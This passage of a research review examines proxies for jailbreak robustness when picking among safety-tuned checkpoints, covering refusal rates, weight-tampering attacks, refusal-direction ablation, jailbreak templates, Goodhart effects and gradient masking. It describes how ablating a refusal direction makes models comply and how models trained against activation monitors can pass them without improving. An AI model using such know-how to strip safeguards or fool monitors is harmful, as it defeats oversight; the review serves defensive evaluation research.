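In Meade and colleagues' study, a refusal rate would have caught two of the SFT-only models, Vicuna-7B and Koala-7B, which were easy to jailbreak and also gave noticeably more harmful responses to plain requests. It failed on the vulnerable models that looked nearly as safe as the robust ones, and those are the kind of models a team has to compare late in a training run.

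### Cheap attacks that use the model's weights

Once a model refuses nearly all plain harmful requests, a team can try a stronger test that still takes little compute. Developers have full access to their own checkpoints, so they can attack a model in ways that its users can't. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the success of such attacks predicts the success of attacks that only change the prompt.

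Their largest experiment was on unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, and not on refusal. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints from each run, which made 65 models with the addition of one other public model. They measured how far each attack restored the models' scores on multiple-choice questions. Attacks that perturbed the input embeddings or the internal activations tended to succeed on the same checkpoints as the best of five prompt attacks. Two milder interventions, removing some of the weights and briefly fine-tuning on harmless text, also tended to succeed on those checkpoints.

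This design has an advantage over Beyer and colleagues' because the UK AI Security Institute contributed an attack that the researchers defending the models could not see. The correlations were generally weaker for this attack but held up for the two milder interventions. Fine-tuning on relevant data gave a more cautious estimate. It did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the Institute's attack on 60. A checkpoint that withstood fine-tuning would therefore probably withstand prompt attacks too.

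There is much less evidence for refusal. On nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and ordinary prompt attacks, which they attribute to the small number of models. The tampering attacks did correlate well with a proprietary multi-turn attack on the same nine models. Even the 65 unlearning checkpoints provide fewer than 65 independent tests, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests. For now, the case for using these attacks to rank safety-trained checkpoints depends mainly on analogy with unlearning.

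### Predicting robustness from similar models

A team that has already red-teamed many other models may be able to use the results to predict a new model's attack success rate, as Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They sent the same prompts to every model and represented the content of each response as a list of numbers. Models that gave similar responses lay close together in an eight-dimensional space, which the paper calls a behavioural geometry. They then predicted the new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbours.

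They tested this on 79 models from 24 providers, repeatedly using 50 models to predict the other 29. They aimed to identify the quarter of models most susceptible to a set of 2,622 prompts. They scored predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which random guessing gives about 0.25 and perfect ranking gives 1. With 50 prompts, similarity alone scored 0.87. Combining it with the new model's own failure rate on those 50 prompts scored 0.94.

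Similarity helped most when there were very few prompts. Adding it to the failure rate reduced the average error in the predicted ASR by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. A team that can send several hundred requests to each checkpoint therefore has little reason to use the method for this purpose, since it can count the failures instead.

The most surprising finding is that harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues suggest that the method detects a model's general behaviour rather than a weakness to particular attacks. It may also detect which developer or family a model comes from, since models from one developer often share training data and safety methods. That would be a legitimate way to predict the ASR of a new company's product, but useless for checkpoints that all have the same origin.

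A second experiment partly addresses this concern. Helm and colleagues gave one model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts (standing instructions a developer places before the conversation). The combined method scored 0.62 with five prompts and 0.86 with 50, so it could distinguish variants of one model. But the attack success rates of these variants ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, a far wider spread than late checkpoints are likely to have.

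The criterion is also easier to predict than a real attacker's success. It uses a fixed set of prompts, each sent as a single message. The prompts used for prediction were a random sample of that set, so the new model's failure rate on 50 of them is the same measurement on fewer prompts. The main results used keyword matching to judge responses. A language-model judge gave similar results, but neither test included an attacker who adapts to the model.

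### Choosing among the twenty checkpoints

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things. Beyer and colleagues ranked models that ranged from barely protected to heavily defended, and across that range the harmfulness rate on plain requests predicts robustness very well. Coalson and Hong's two defended models and Meade and colleagues' imitation model are at the safe end of the range, where results on plain requests no longer distinguish models. Kapoor and colleagues compared prompts within one model, so their correlations can help a red team choose attacks but not a checkpoint.

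Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of attack. Mistral-7B was weaker than Qwen2.5-7B with no attack but stronger under templates. One of Coalson and Hong's defended models was safer than the original against GCG but less safe against PAIR, so no single harmfulness rate could have ranked the two correctly for both attacks. Beyer and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a request as broken if any of six attacks works. That suits a team worried about an attacker with many methods, but it can hide a checkpoint's weakness to a particular attack.

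For the team with twenty checkpoints, the refusal rate is therefore most useful for ruling some out. Several hundred plain harmful requests, with more than one sampled response to each, should reveal the checkpoints that have learned too little or have lost their safety training. Repeated responses to one request are not independent, so ten responses to each of 300 requests give less information than one response to each of 3,000. The test also needs harmless requests, to catch checkpoints that are too cautious.

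If many checkpoints still have failure rates near zero, the red team can use its first results to build a better quick test. Chang and colleagues compared how well 91 jailbreak templates worked on different models. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a second model in 2.2% of cases if both models came from the same pretraining run, and in 25.3% if they came from different runs on the same data. After red-teaming one checkpoint, the team could send the templates that worked best to the other nineteen. This would take little more effort than sending plain requests, and the failure rates would be well above zero.

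This test would still use a fixed set of attacks, so a checkpoint that resists them would also need to be tested with its own adaptive attack. Chang and colleagues' models had all completed the same fine-tuning, so template rankings may be less stable between early and late checkpoints than across those models. Prompts optimised by a program against one model may also transfer less well than general templates. Meade and colleagues found that GCG strings optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, though these two models do not share a pretraining run.

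## Signals from internal representations

Once late checkpoints refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, the refusal rate no longer distinguishes them, but they may still differ internally. Two models can refuse in the same words even though one came much closer to answering. Measuring their internal representations might reveal this difference with a single pass over the prompts and no judge.

### Activations and the refusal direction

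A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. These lists are the model's activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To study refusal, they usually read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its first token.

The refusal direction dates from 2024, when Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models. At a given layer and token position, they calculated

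r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. Removing this direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. On HarmBench, removing it raised Qwen 7B's rate of harmful responses from 7.0% to 79.2%. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that changing the activations changes the behaviour.

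Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed geometrically, although steering a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The estimated direction can also depend on how prompts are labeled. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two methods can give different directions when a model answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one.

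### Projection and separability

The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation lies along it. Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, with an average of (1, 1) on harmless prompts and (4, 5) on harmful ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), so the projection of an activation (a, b) is 0.6a + 0.8b.

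| Prompt | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless prompt | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Average harmful prompt | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| A harmful request inside a jailbreak | (2, 2) | 2.8 |

The jailbreak in this invented example lies much closer to the harmless prompts than to the harmful ones.

Separability is how well the projections distinguish two groups of prompts. The usual measure is the AUC (also written AUROC), which is 1 if every harmful prompt has a higher projection than every harmless one and 0.5 if the order is no better than chance. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, also use a ratio:

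separability = (difference between the average projections)² / (sum of the two variances)

In the example, the averages are 5 apart. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 12.5, and for normally distributed projections the AUC is almost 1. If the standard deviations are 5, the ratio is 0.5 and the AUC is only 0.76. A team comparing checkpoints needs such a measure because fine-tuning can stretch all the activations, which increases the distance between the averages without making the groups easier to tell apart.

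### The case for internal signals

The main argument for these signals is that they can change before behaviour does. Suppose the two-number model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 3. If further training lowers the average projection of harmful prompts from 6.4 to 4, the model may still refuse nearly every plain request, but an attacker has to lower the projection by only 1.0 instead of 3.4. This loss of margin would show up in the projection but not in the refusal rate. Real models have no known threshold this simple, so whether the margin predicts robustness has to be tested.

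Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, appear to offer strong support. They varied the persona described in the system prompt and kept the jailbreaks the same. Without a jailbreak, no harmful request succeeded under any persona, so the refusal rate was the same for all of them. But under one attack, the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-2-13B ranged from 6% with an agreeable persona to 38% with an open-minded one. Park and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict whether an attack would succeed from the activation at the end of the attacked prompt, and used the classifier's weights as a direction. At an early layer, each persona's average projection onto this direction had a correlation of 0.963 with its ASR.

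Each data point is a persona, and all the points come from one model with fixed weights under one attack. The reported p-value of 0.009 matches a calculation with just five points. The correlation shows that the projection identified the contexts in which this model was vulnerable, but it provides no evidence about whether the projection can identify the more robust of two checkpoints, let alone the better training run.

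Park and colleagues call the direction refusal-related, but it also came from attack results. They fitted it to successes and failures on the same personas, not to harmful and harmless prompts. The classifier distinguished successes from failures with an AUC of about 0.97. Since a persona's ASR is the average of those outcomes, the average of a score that predicts them so well will almost inevitably correlate with it. When they applied the direction to 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as a philosophy tutor and a performance engineer, the correlation fell to 0.61. A team would have to attack a model before it could calculate this signal.

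The study also found that the difference in robustness between two models can depend on the system prompt. Under the same type of attack, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar attack success rates with the default prompt (88% and 90%), but with an extraverted persona the rates were 80% and 38%. A signal that perfectly predicts robustness under one system prompt could therefore rank two models wrongly under another.

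### Jailbreaks that land near the harmless cluster

A signal that needed only plain prompts would be more convenient, but in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) suggest why it could fail. They trained small models (about three million parameters) on an artificial language in which each input combines tasks with text to perform them on. Some combinations counted as unsafe, and safety fine-tuning taught the models to answer these with a null token, the equivalent of a refusal.

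After this training, the activations formed one cluster for safe inputs and another for unsafe ones. Jain and colleagues located each input by calculating

τ = distance from the unsafe average − distance from the safe average

which is positive for inputs nearer the safe cluster. Successful jailbreaks moved towards the safe cluster, and stronger attacks moved closer to it. Their explanation is that fine-tuning makes a small change to the weights that acts mainly on inputs resembling the unsafe training examples. A jailbreak that doesn't resemble them barely triggers the change, so the model processes it as a safe input. Llama chat models formed similar clusters, though the detailed analysis of jailbreaks used the small models.

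DPO and unlearning pushed the clusters further apart than SFT did. Unlearning here means penalising the model for producing unsafe answers. The table shows how robustness changed at the higher of two learning rates.

| Training method | Null responses to plain unsafe inputs | Success when a safe task accompanies an unsafe one | Success when the text mixes safe and unsafe material | Success with tasks absent from safety training |
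|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 99.6% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

Greater separation was associated with much better resistance to the weakest attack. Results on plain inputs were nearly identical and would not have revealed this difference. Greater separation made almost no difference to resistance against the two stronger attacks.

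The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose more training moves the average plain harmful prompt from (4, 5) to (7, 9) but leaves the jailbreak at (2, 2). The distance between the two averages doubles from 5 to 10, but the refusal direction stays the same, so the jailbreak's projection is still 2.8. Separability on plain prompts depends only on where those prompts lie, and an attacker chooses prompts that lie elsewhere.

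Jain and colleagues examined only successful attacks in this part of their analysis, so they could not say how well closeness to the safe cluster distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. A jailbreak can also suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao et al. (2025), as described in *Minionese* (2026), found this in experiments that identified separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

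### Harmfulness scores that favour failed attacks

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared successful attacks with failed ones in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each once in plain form and once inside a jailbreak template. They also trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on earlier tokens. The classifier is trained on the same kind of labels as a refusal direction, but its score is not a projection onto one. Its AUC on held-out prompts was 0.985, which would normally count as excellent validation.

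| | Plain requests | Requests in a template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to harmful requests | 5% | 27% |
| AUC for harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUC for successful against failed harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The templates made the harmful requests more dangerous and lowered their harmfulness scores. Among the 100 harmful requests in templates, a successful one scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time (95% confidence interval 11% to 34%). Four other internal measurements, including one that uses the scores the model gives to refusal tokens, had values between 0.145 and 0.248. A filter set to block about 5% of harmless requests stopped 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed without it, but only 14.8% of those that would have succeeded.

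This pattern fits Jain and colleagues' explanation, since a template that makes a request look less harmful would both lower the score and help the attack. Among requests already known to be harmful, a low score is still not a dependable warning sign, although reversing the ranking would turn an AUC of 0.220 into 0.780. For attacks on the same Llama model, the AUC was 0.19 for GCG and 0.48 for PAIR, so a reversed score would help with GCG but be nearly useless for PAIR. The score was also close to chance on Mistral, which complied with 68% of harmful requests even in plain form.

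The evidence is also limited because only 27 attacks succeeded in the main test. A second judge counted just 14 of those as successes, though the AUC remained 0.220. Luo and colleagues also tested other models and attacks, but their 23 comparisons share so many requests that they estimate the set is equivalent to about 2.5 independent comparisons. They ranked prompts within a model and didn't test whether an average score could rank checkpoints. Still, their result removes a common reason for trusting such a score, because the attacks were ranked in the wrong order despite a nearly perfect AUC for harmful intent.

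### Separability across training recipes

Comparing training recipes is closer to the problem of choosing a checkpoint. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when safety material entered the data. This material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations containing refusals and, in some runs, tags marking harmful text. They introduced it at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, and pretrained a further model only on safe text, without this material. They then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included some safety examples.

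Linear classifiers separated safe from unsafe web text best in the models with the earliest start. The advantage was slight without harmful-content tags and clearer with them. Under ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to the models' susceptibility to GCG. Sam and colleagues also tested SafeBeam, a decoding method that discards continuations the model predicts will probably lead to a harmful-content tag. With SafeBeam, the models that started after 20% or 60% of the tokens resisted GCG better than those that started at the beginning, despite their lower separability.

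Four starting points and one type of attack can't rule out a relationship between separability and robustness. An earlier start also meant more safety data, so timing was not the only difference. Separability was associated with safety in some conditions. On harmful requests without an optimised attack, SafeBeam worked best in the models with the earliest start, probably because it depends on the model's ability to recognise text that deserves a tag. The classifiers measured that ability on web text, but they didn't measure whether the model would refuse a request optimised against it.

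### Separable activations that don't control refusal

Brugere and colleagues deliberately broke the link between separability and refusal by training a model to represent harmful and harmless prompts similarly along the refusal direction while preserving its refusals and ordinary answers. The method defends against people who edit a published model's weights to remove that direction. Training against an internal signal creates its own problems, but the experiment is useful here because it changes separability while trying to keep behaviour fixed.

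They compared the refusal direction with a second direction, found with a standard method for separating the two groups as well as possible. The harm scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how far Llama-3.2-1B complied with harmful requests after an attacker removed each direction.

| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AUC along the refusal direction | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUC along the second direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |
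| Harm after removing the refusal direction | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Harm after removing the second direction | 0.395 | 0.036 |

After training, the refusal direction separated the groups of prompts no better than chance, while the second direction still separated them almost perfectly. Removing the second direction hardly affected the trained model's refusals, so the model relied little on it to refuse, despite its high AUC. Even in the original model, the second direction separated the prompts slightly better than the refusal direction but had less control over refusal. It also separated them at the first layer, before the processing that leads to a refusal. Brugere and colleagues conclude that it tracks the content of the prompt.

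Two groups of activations can overlap along the line between their averages and still be easy to separate. Suppose the harmless average is (0, 0) and the harmful average is (1, 0.2), and in both groups the first number has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 0.05. The line between the averages points almost entirely along the first number, where the spread is much larger than the difference between the groups. If the activations are normally distributed, projecting them onto this line gives an AUC of about 0.53, while using only the second number gives about 0.998.

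During this training, the AUC of the refusal direction fell from 0.999 to 0.91 within 25 steps and to 0.60 within 100, which would have looked like a collapse of safety to a team tracking it. But the trained models kept refusing, and a classifier free to use any linear direction stayed above 0.97 throughout. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained the same way became more robust to attacks that supply the opening of a compliant response, with its average harm score falling from 0.101 to 0.022. The training included such openings, so the low separability may not have caused the improvement. The study tested only weight edits and supplied openings, so it doesn't show how the trained models would respond to jailbreaks that use ordinary messages.

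### Content, refusal and the outcome under attack

A representation score may track the content of a request, the model's decision to refuse it, or whether an attack succeeds. These are hard to distinguish using plain prompts. If a model refuses every plain harmful request and answers every harmless one, the harmful requests are exactly the refused ones, and the data contain no harmful answers. A direction fitted to such data could represent either the content or the refusal, and a high AUC would not show which.

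| What the score may track | Labels for fitting it | A test of the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the request | Harmful or harmless | Does the score already separate the prompts at the first layer? |
| Decision to refuse | Refused or answered, including cases where this differs from harmful or harmless | Does changing the activation along the direction change refusals? |
| Outcome under attack | Attack succeeded or failed | Does the score predict results for attacks and checkpoints that played no part in fitting it? |

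Evidence for one of these interpretations isn't evidence for the others. Arditi and colleagues' interventions provide strong evidence that the direction they identified affects refusal, but don't establish how far a new jailbreak will move a prompt along it.

Activations contain some information about whether an attack will succeed. When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on attack results instead of harmfulness, using the same internal measurements, its AUC for requests in templates rose from 0.220 to 0.930. The AUC was still 0.875 on a family of templates left out of training. On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of attacks, it was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. Luo and colleagues also cite work by Kirch et al. in which classifiers trained on the results of some attacks did worse than chance on others.

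The team with twenty checkpoints could fit such a score to the red-team results from two of them and apply it to the other eighteen. That would assume that a pattern of activations means the same thing after the weights change. Luo and colleagues and Park and colleagues didn't test this assumption, because they fitted and tested each classifier on the same model.

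## What happens when a signal is optimised or used for selection

A team can monitor a training signal and act only if the value looks wrong, release the checkpoint with the best value, or train the model to raise the value. Each use puts more optimisation pressure on the signal than the one before. A proxy that is valid for monitoring may fail in the other two uses, because they favour high values whether those come from robustness or from error.

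The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How badly the measure fails depends on how strongly people select on it and what kind of errors it has.

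### Choosing the best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose that the proxy and robustness are jointly normal across checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.7. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The checkpoint with the best proxy value therefore has an expected robustness of

0.7 × 1.87 ≈ 1.31 standard deviations above the mean

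If the true attack success rates (ASRs) average 30% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the chosen checkpoint has an expected ASR of about 26.1%, compared with about 24.4% for the most robust of the twenty. If the team red-teams the top two by proxy and correctly keeps the better one, the expected ASR falls to about 25.2%, a gain of about 1.6 standard deviations over the average. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so these gains would be smaller in practice.

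When a checkpoint is chosen for having the best proxy value, that value will usually exaggerate its robustness. If the proxy equals robustness plus an independent error, and its correlation with robustness is 0.7, then on average 51% of the chosen checkpoint's lead over the average checkpoint is error. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), citing Smith and Winkler, notes that selection produces overestimates even when each estimate is unbiased. A disappointing red-team result for the chosen checkpoint is therefore normal and doesn't show that the proxy was useless.

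If the errors are normally distributed, stricter selection on the proxy keeps increasing expected robustness. The checkpoint with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 would have an expected robustness 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. But the proxy becomes worse at ranking the top-scoring checkpoints, since its correlation with robustness is only about 0.34 among the top 5%.

### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

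In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) formally define the possible outcomes of selection. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They model optimisation as keeping only the candidates with M above a threshold m, then let m rise towards its limit.

| Outcome | Correlation of proxy and goal above the threshold | Average goal above the threshold |
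|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum |

The jointly normal case is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for large m

average goal above the threshold ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, which ensures that the proxy and the goal are positively correlated to begin with. The 0.7 in the example ensures this too.

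The result changes if the error has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal. Suppose half of all checkpoints are robust (G = 1) and half are fragile (G = 0), and the chance that the error exceeds x is (0.589/x)³ for any x above 0.589. The correlation between proxy and goal is again 0.7. The table compares this error with a normal error of the same variance.

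| Checkpoints kept | Share robust, heavy-tailed error | Share robust, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 53% | 95% | 82% |
| Top 5% | 84% | 99% |
| Top 0.1% | 62% | Over 99.9% |

With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection works very well, but strict selection undoes most of the benefit. Only an extreme error can give a checkpoint an extreme value, and such errors are almost as common among fragile checkpoints as among robust ones. Both kinds of error produce the same correlation, so a team can't tell from the correlation which kind it has.

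El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar rise and fall for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. They call this strong Goodhart because further selection does harm. Under the 2025 definitions it is weak, because the goal returns to its average, not its minimum. If the error is independent of the goal, selection never does worse on average than a random choice, because a candidate with a higher goal value is always at least as likely to pass the threshold.

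Strong Goodhart in the 2025 sense therefore requires the error to depend on the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest. In one version, the average goal is 1 before selection and about 1/m² above a high threshold m, so a threshold of 20 reduces it to about 0.0025. Similarly, a team that selected for divergence from the base model could end up choosing a training run that badly damaged the model, since such damage could produce both an enormous divergence and very few refusals.

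El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.99, that is about 14%, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. For 0.7, the formula gives 102%, which would rule out any selection. This is too strict as a general rule. They derive it for small, heavy-tailed errors, and choosing the top 5% helps in both columns of the table.

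*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system or, therefore, know the tail of the error distribution. The argument is weaker for jailbreak robustness, which a red team can at least estimate. But red-teaming two checkpoints would reveal almost nothing about errors that occur in one checkpoint in a hundred.

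The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyses proxies whose errors are independent of the goal. It acknowledges that real errors seldom are, and that training is not the same as picking from a fixed set of candidates. A reviewer adds that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, which is unlike random noise. Jailbreaks are an example, since an attacker deliberately looks for such conditions.

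### The CLEVER score

Researchers have tried to replace attacks on image classifiers with a measurement, and the attempt shows how a well-validated proxy can fail. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. An attack can show that a change of a certain size is enough to cause a wrong label, but a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates, without running any attack, a size below which no change can succeed.

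The CLEVER score depends on the margin, which is the classifier's score for its chosen label minus its score for another label, and on the margin's gradient, which measures how fast the margin can fall as the image changes. If the margin is 2 and it falls by at most 10 per unit of change anywhere near the image, no change smaller than 2/10 = 0.2 can flip the label. Finding the steepest gradient exactly is impractical, so CLEVER samples 500 batches of 1,024 random points near the image, takes the largest gradient from each batch and estimates the overall maximum statistically.

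Weng and colleagues checked the score against two attacks on 11 networks. For at least 96% of images on two of the three largest networks, the score was below the change that the attacks needed, as a lower bound should be. The score was also usually higher when a network had a defence. On one dataset, defensive distillation raised the average score from 0.072 to 0.130 and the change needed by the stronger attack from 0.195 to 0.285. By the standards of convergent validity, this was good evidence for the score.

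Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, described a network on which CLEVER would fail. The network rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit. The rounded function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random point is almost certainly zero. CLEVER would give this network its highest possible score, although rounding this fine hardly changes how the network classifies images or how easily an attacker can fool it. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with ramps too narrow to find by random sampling. He also pointed out that ordinary numerical rounding errors can produce zero gradients, in which case the user would see a good score and no warning.

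This is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless for finding attacks but the inputs that fool it still exist. In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) stress that the score is for designers who know how their own network works and so can skip the rounding step when calculating gradients. With this correction, coarse rounding lowered the average score on one test from 0.142 to 0.102 rather than raising it. The reply deals with masking that the designer knows about, but Goodfellow's concern about silent failure still applies to masking that arises unnoticed during training.

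Training can produce masking without anyone intending it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained to withstand a quick attack that calculates the gradient only once. A network can satisfy this training by becoming robust, or by changing so that the quick attack no longer finds good adversarial examples. For one trained network, examples calculated from its own gradients caused errors on 26.6% of images, compared with 36.3% for examples calculated on a different, undefended network.

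### Masking in a language model

The nearest counterpart in a language model is fine-tuning that defeats gradient-based attacks such as GCG but leaves working jailbreaks in place. Saturation could cause this. If a model chooses between refusing and complying by a logistic function, the slope of the refusal probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.000001 when p is 0.999999. With so small a slope, a search guided by the refusal probability would stall, and that probability would look excellent even if a differently worded prompt still worked. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers of ballot images that had become almost completely confident. Using the scores before they are converted to probabilities avoids this problem, but gradients can still point in unhelpful directions.

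Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list as one warning sign of gradient masking that attacks without gradient access do better than attacks with it. Coalson and Hong's second defended model shows this sign, since PAIR, which only sends messages, broke it more often than GCG, which uses gradients. The sign is weaker evidence of masking in language models, because PAIR rewrites the request and can reach prompts that GCG never tries. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a model can pass all the usual checks and still have masked gradients.

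### Training on the signal

Training on a signal puts more pressure on it than choosing among twenty checkpoints does, because training can produce models that random variation almost never would. The KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the model can move, but does not always stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward has a heavy-tailed error, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high usefulness. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light tails. This is reassuring about reward models, but doesn't show that divergence or refusal likelihood would behave the same way.

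Training a model to diverge from the base model rewards any difference, including new punctuation, as contrastive decoding showed. Divergence could still predict robustness if the increase comes from a stronger tendency to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. The team can test this by starting the model's answers with harmful text that differs in wording and length from the openings used in training, then counting how often the model returns to a refusal. It should also measure divergence on harmless text. If that has risen just as much, most of the change is probably unrelated to safety.

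The likelihood of a fixed refusal is a useful signal because a model more inclined to refuse at the start gives an attacker fewer compliant openings. But training can raise that likelihood through a different shortcut, by making the sentence more likely after every prompt or only after plainly worded harmful ones. Testing harmless requests would reveal general overcaution. To check for refusals that depend on plain wording, the team can put harmful requests into forms that training did not include, sample several responses to each, and have a judge look for harmful help instead of the trained sentence.

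The team can also train on the attacks in its own evaluation, but the ASR on those attacks is then not an independent criterion. Robustness may still improve if the model learns to recognise disguised harmful intent rather than particular disguises. To test this, the team needs to leave entire types of attack out of training, not just a few prompts from each, and include an attacker in the evaluation who adapts to the new model. *MaskForge* (2026) gives an example from diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Preference training on safety examples consistently weakened two earlier attacks but barely affected a newer adaptive one.

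Internal signals carry a similar risk, because a model trained against a monitor of its activations can learn to pass the monitor without behaving any better. Conversely, in the INSEP experiment, separability along the refusal direction collapsed while the model kept refusing.

### When optimising a proxy works

Adversarial training also optimises a proxy, the loss on the attacks it generates during training, and it can produce real robustness. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine published defences for image classifiers relied on masked gradients, and their new attacks reduced accuracy below 10% for six of the seven. The adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard dataset. It trains models against a strong attack that takes many gradient steps, which makes Tramèr and colleagues' shortcut much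 harder to take. However, training against one kind of image change gave only limited protection against others.

Safety fine-tuning on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples had similar success. It also lowered the attack success rate (ASR) under GCG, an attack that the training did not include.

Optimising a signal weakens the evidence it provides, but doesn't prove that the model is fragile. Suppose half of all training recipes produce robust models, and a high signal appears in 90% of robust models and 20% of fragile ones. A model with a high signal is then robust with probability 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or about 82%. If a team trains on the signal until it is high in 99% of robust models and 95% of fragile ones, that probability falls to about 51%, barely above the original 50%. The model is still no more likely to be fragile than before anyone measured the signal, and it is less likely to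 be fragile if the training also made more models robust.

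## How to test a proxy across training runs

Researchers have already tried to validate training-time measurements on thousands of image classifiers. Few of those measurements matter for jailbreaks, but their failures show what a validation study for safety fine-tuning has to rule out.

### Forty measures of generalisation

A classifier's generalisation gap is its error rate on new images minus its error rate on the images it trained on. Theorists have proposed many quantities that should be larger when the gap is larger. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested 40 of them in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate, and trained a network with each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped every run at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the gap.

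They used Kendall correlation to compare each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by gap. They computed it over all the networks, then among networks that differed in a single setting, averaging the second result over the settings. A useful measure should have high positive values for both correlations.

| Measure | All networks pooled | One setting changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
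| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
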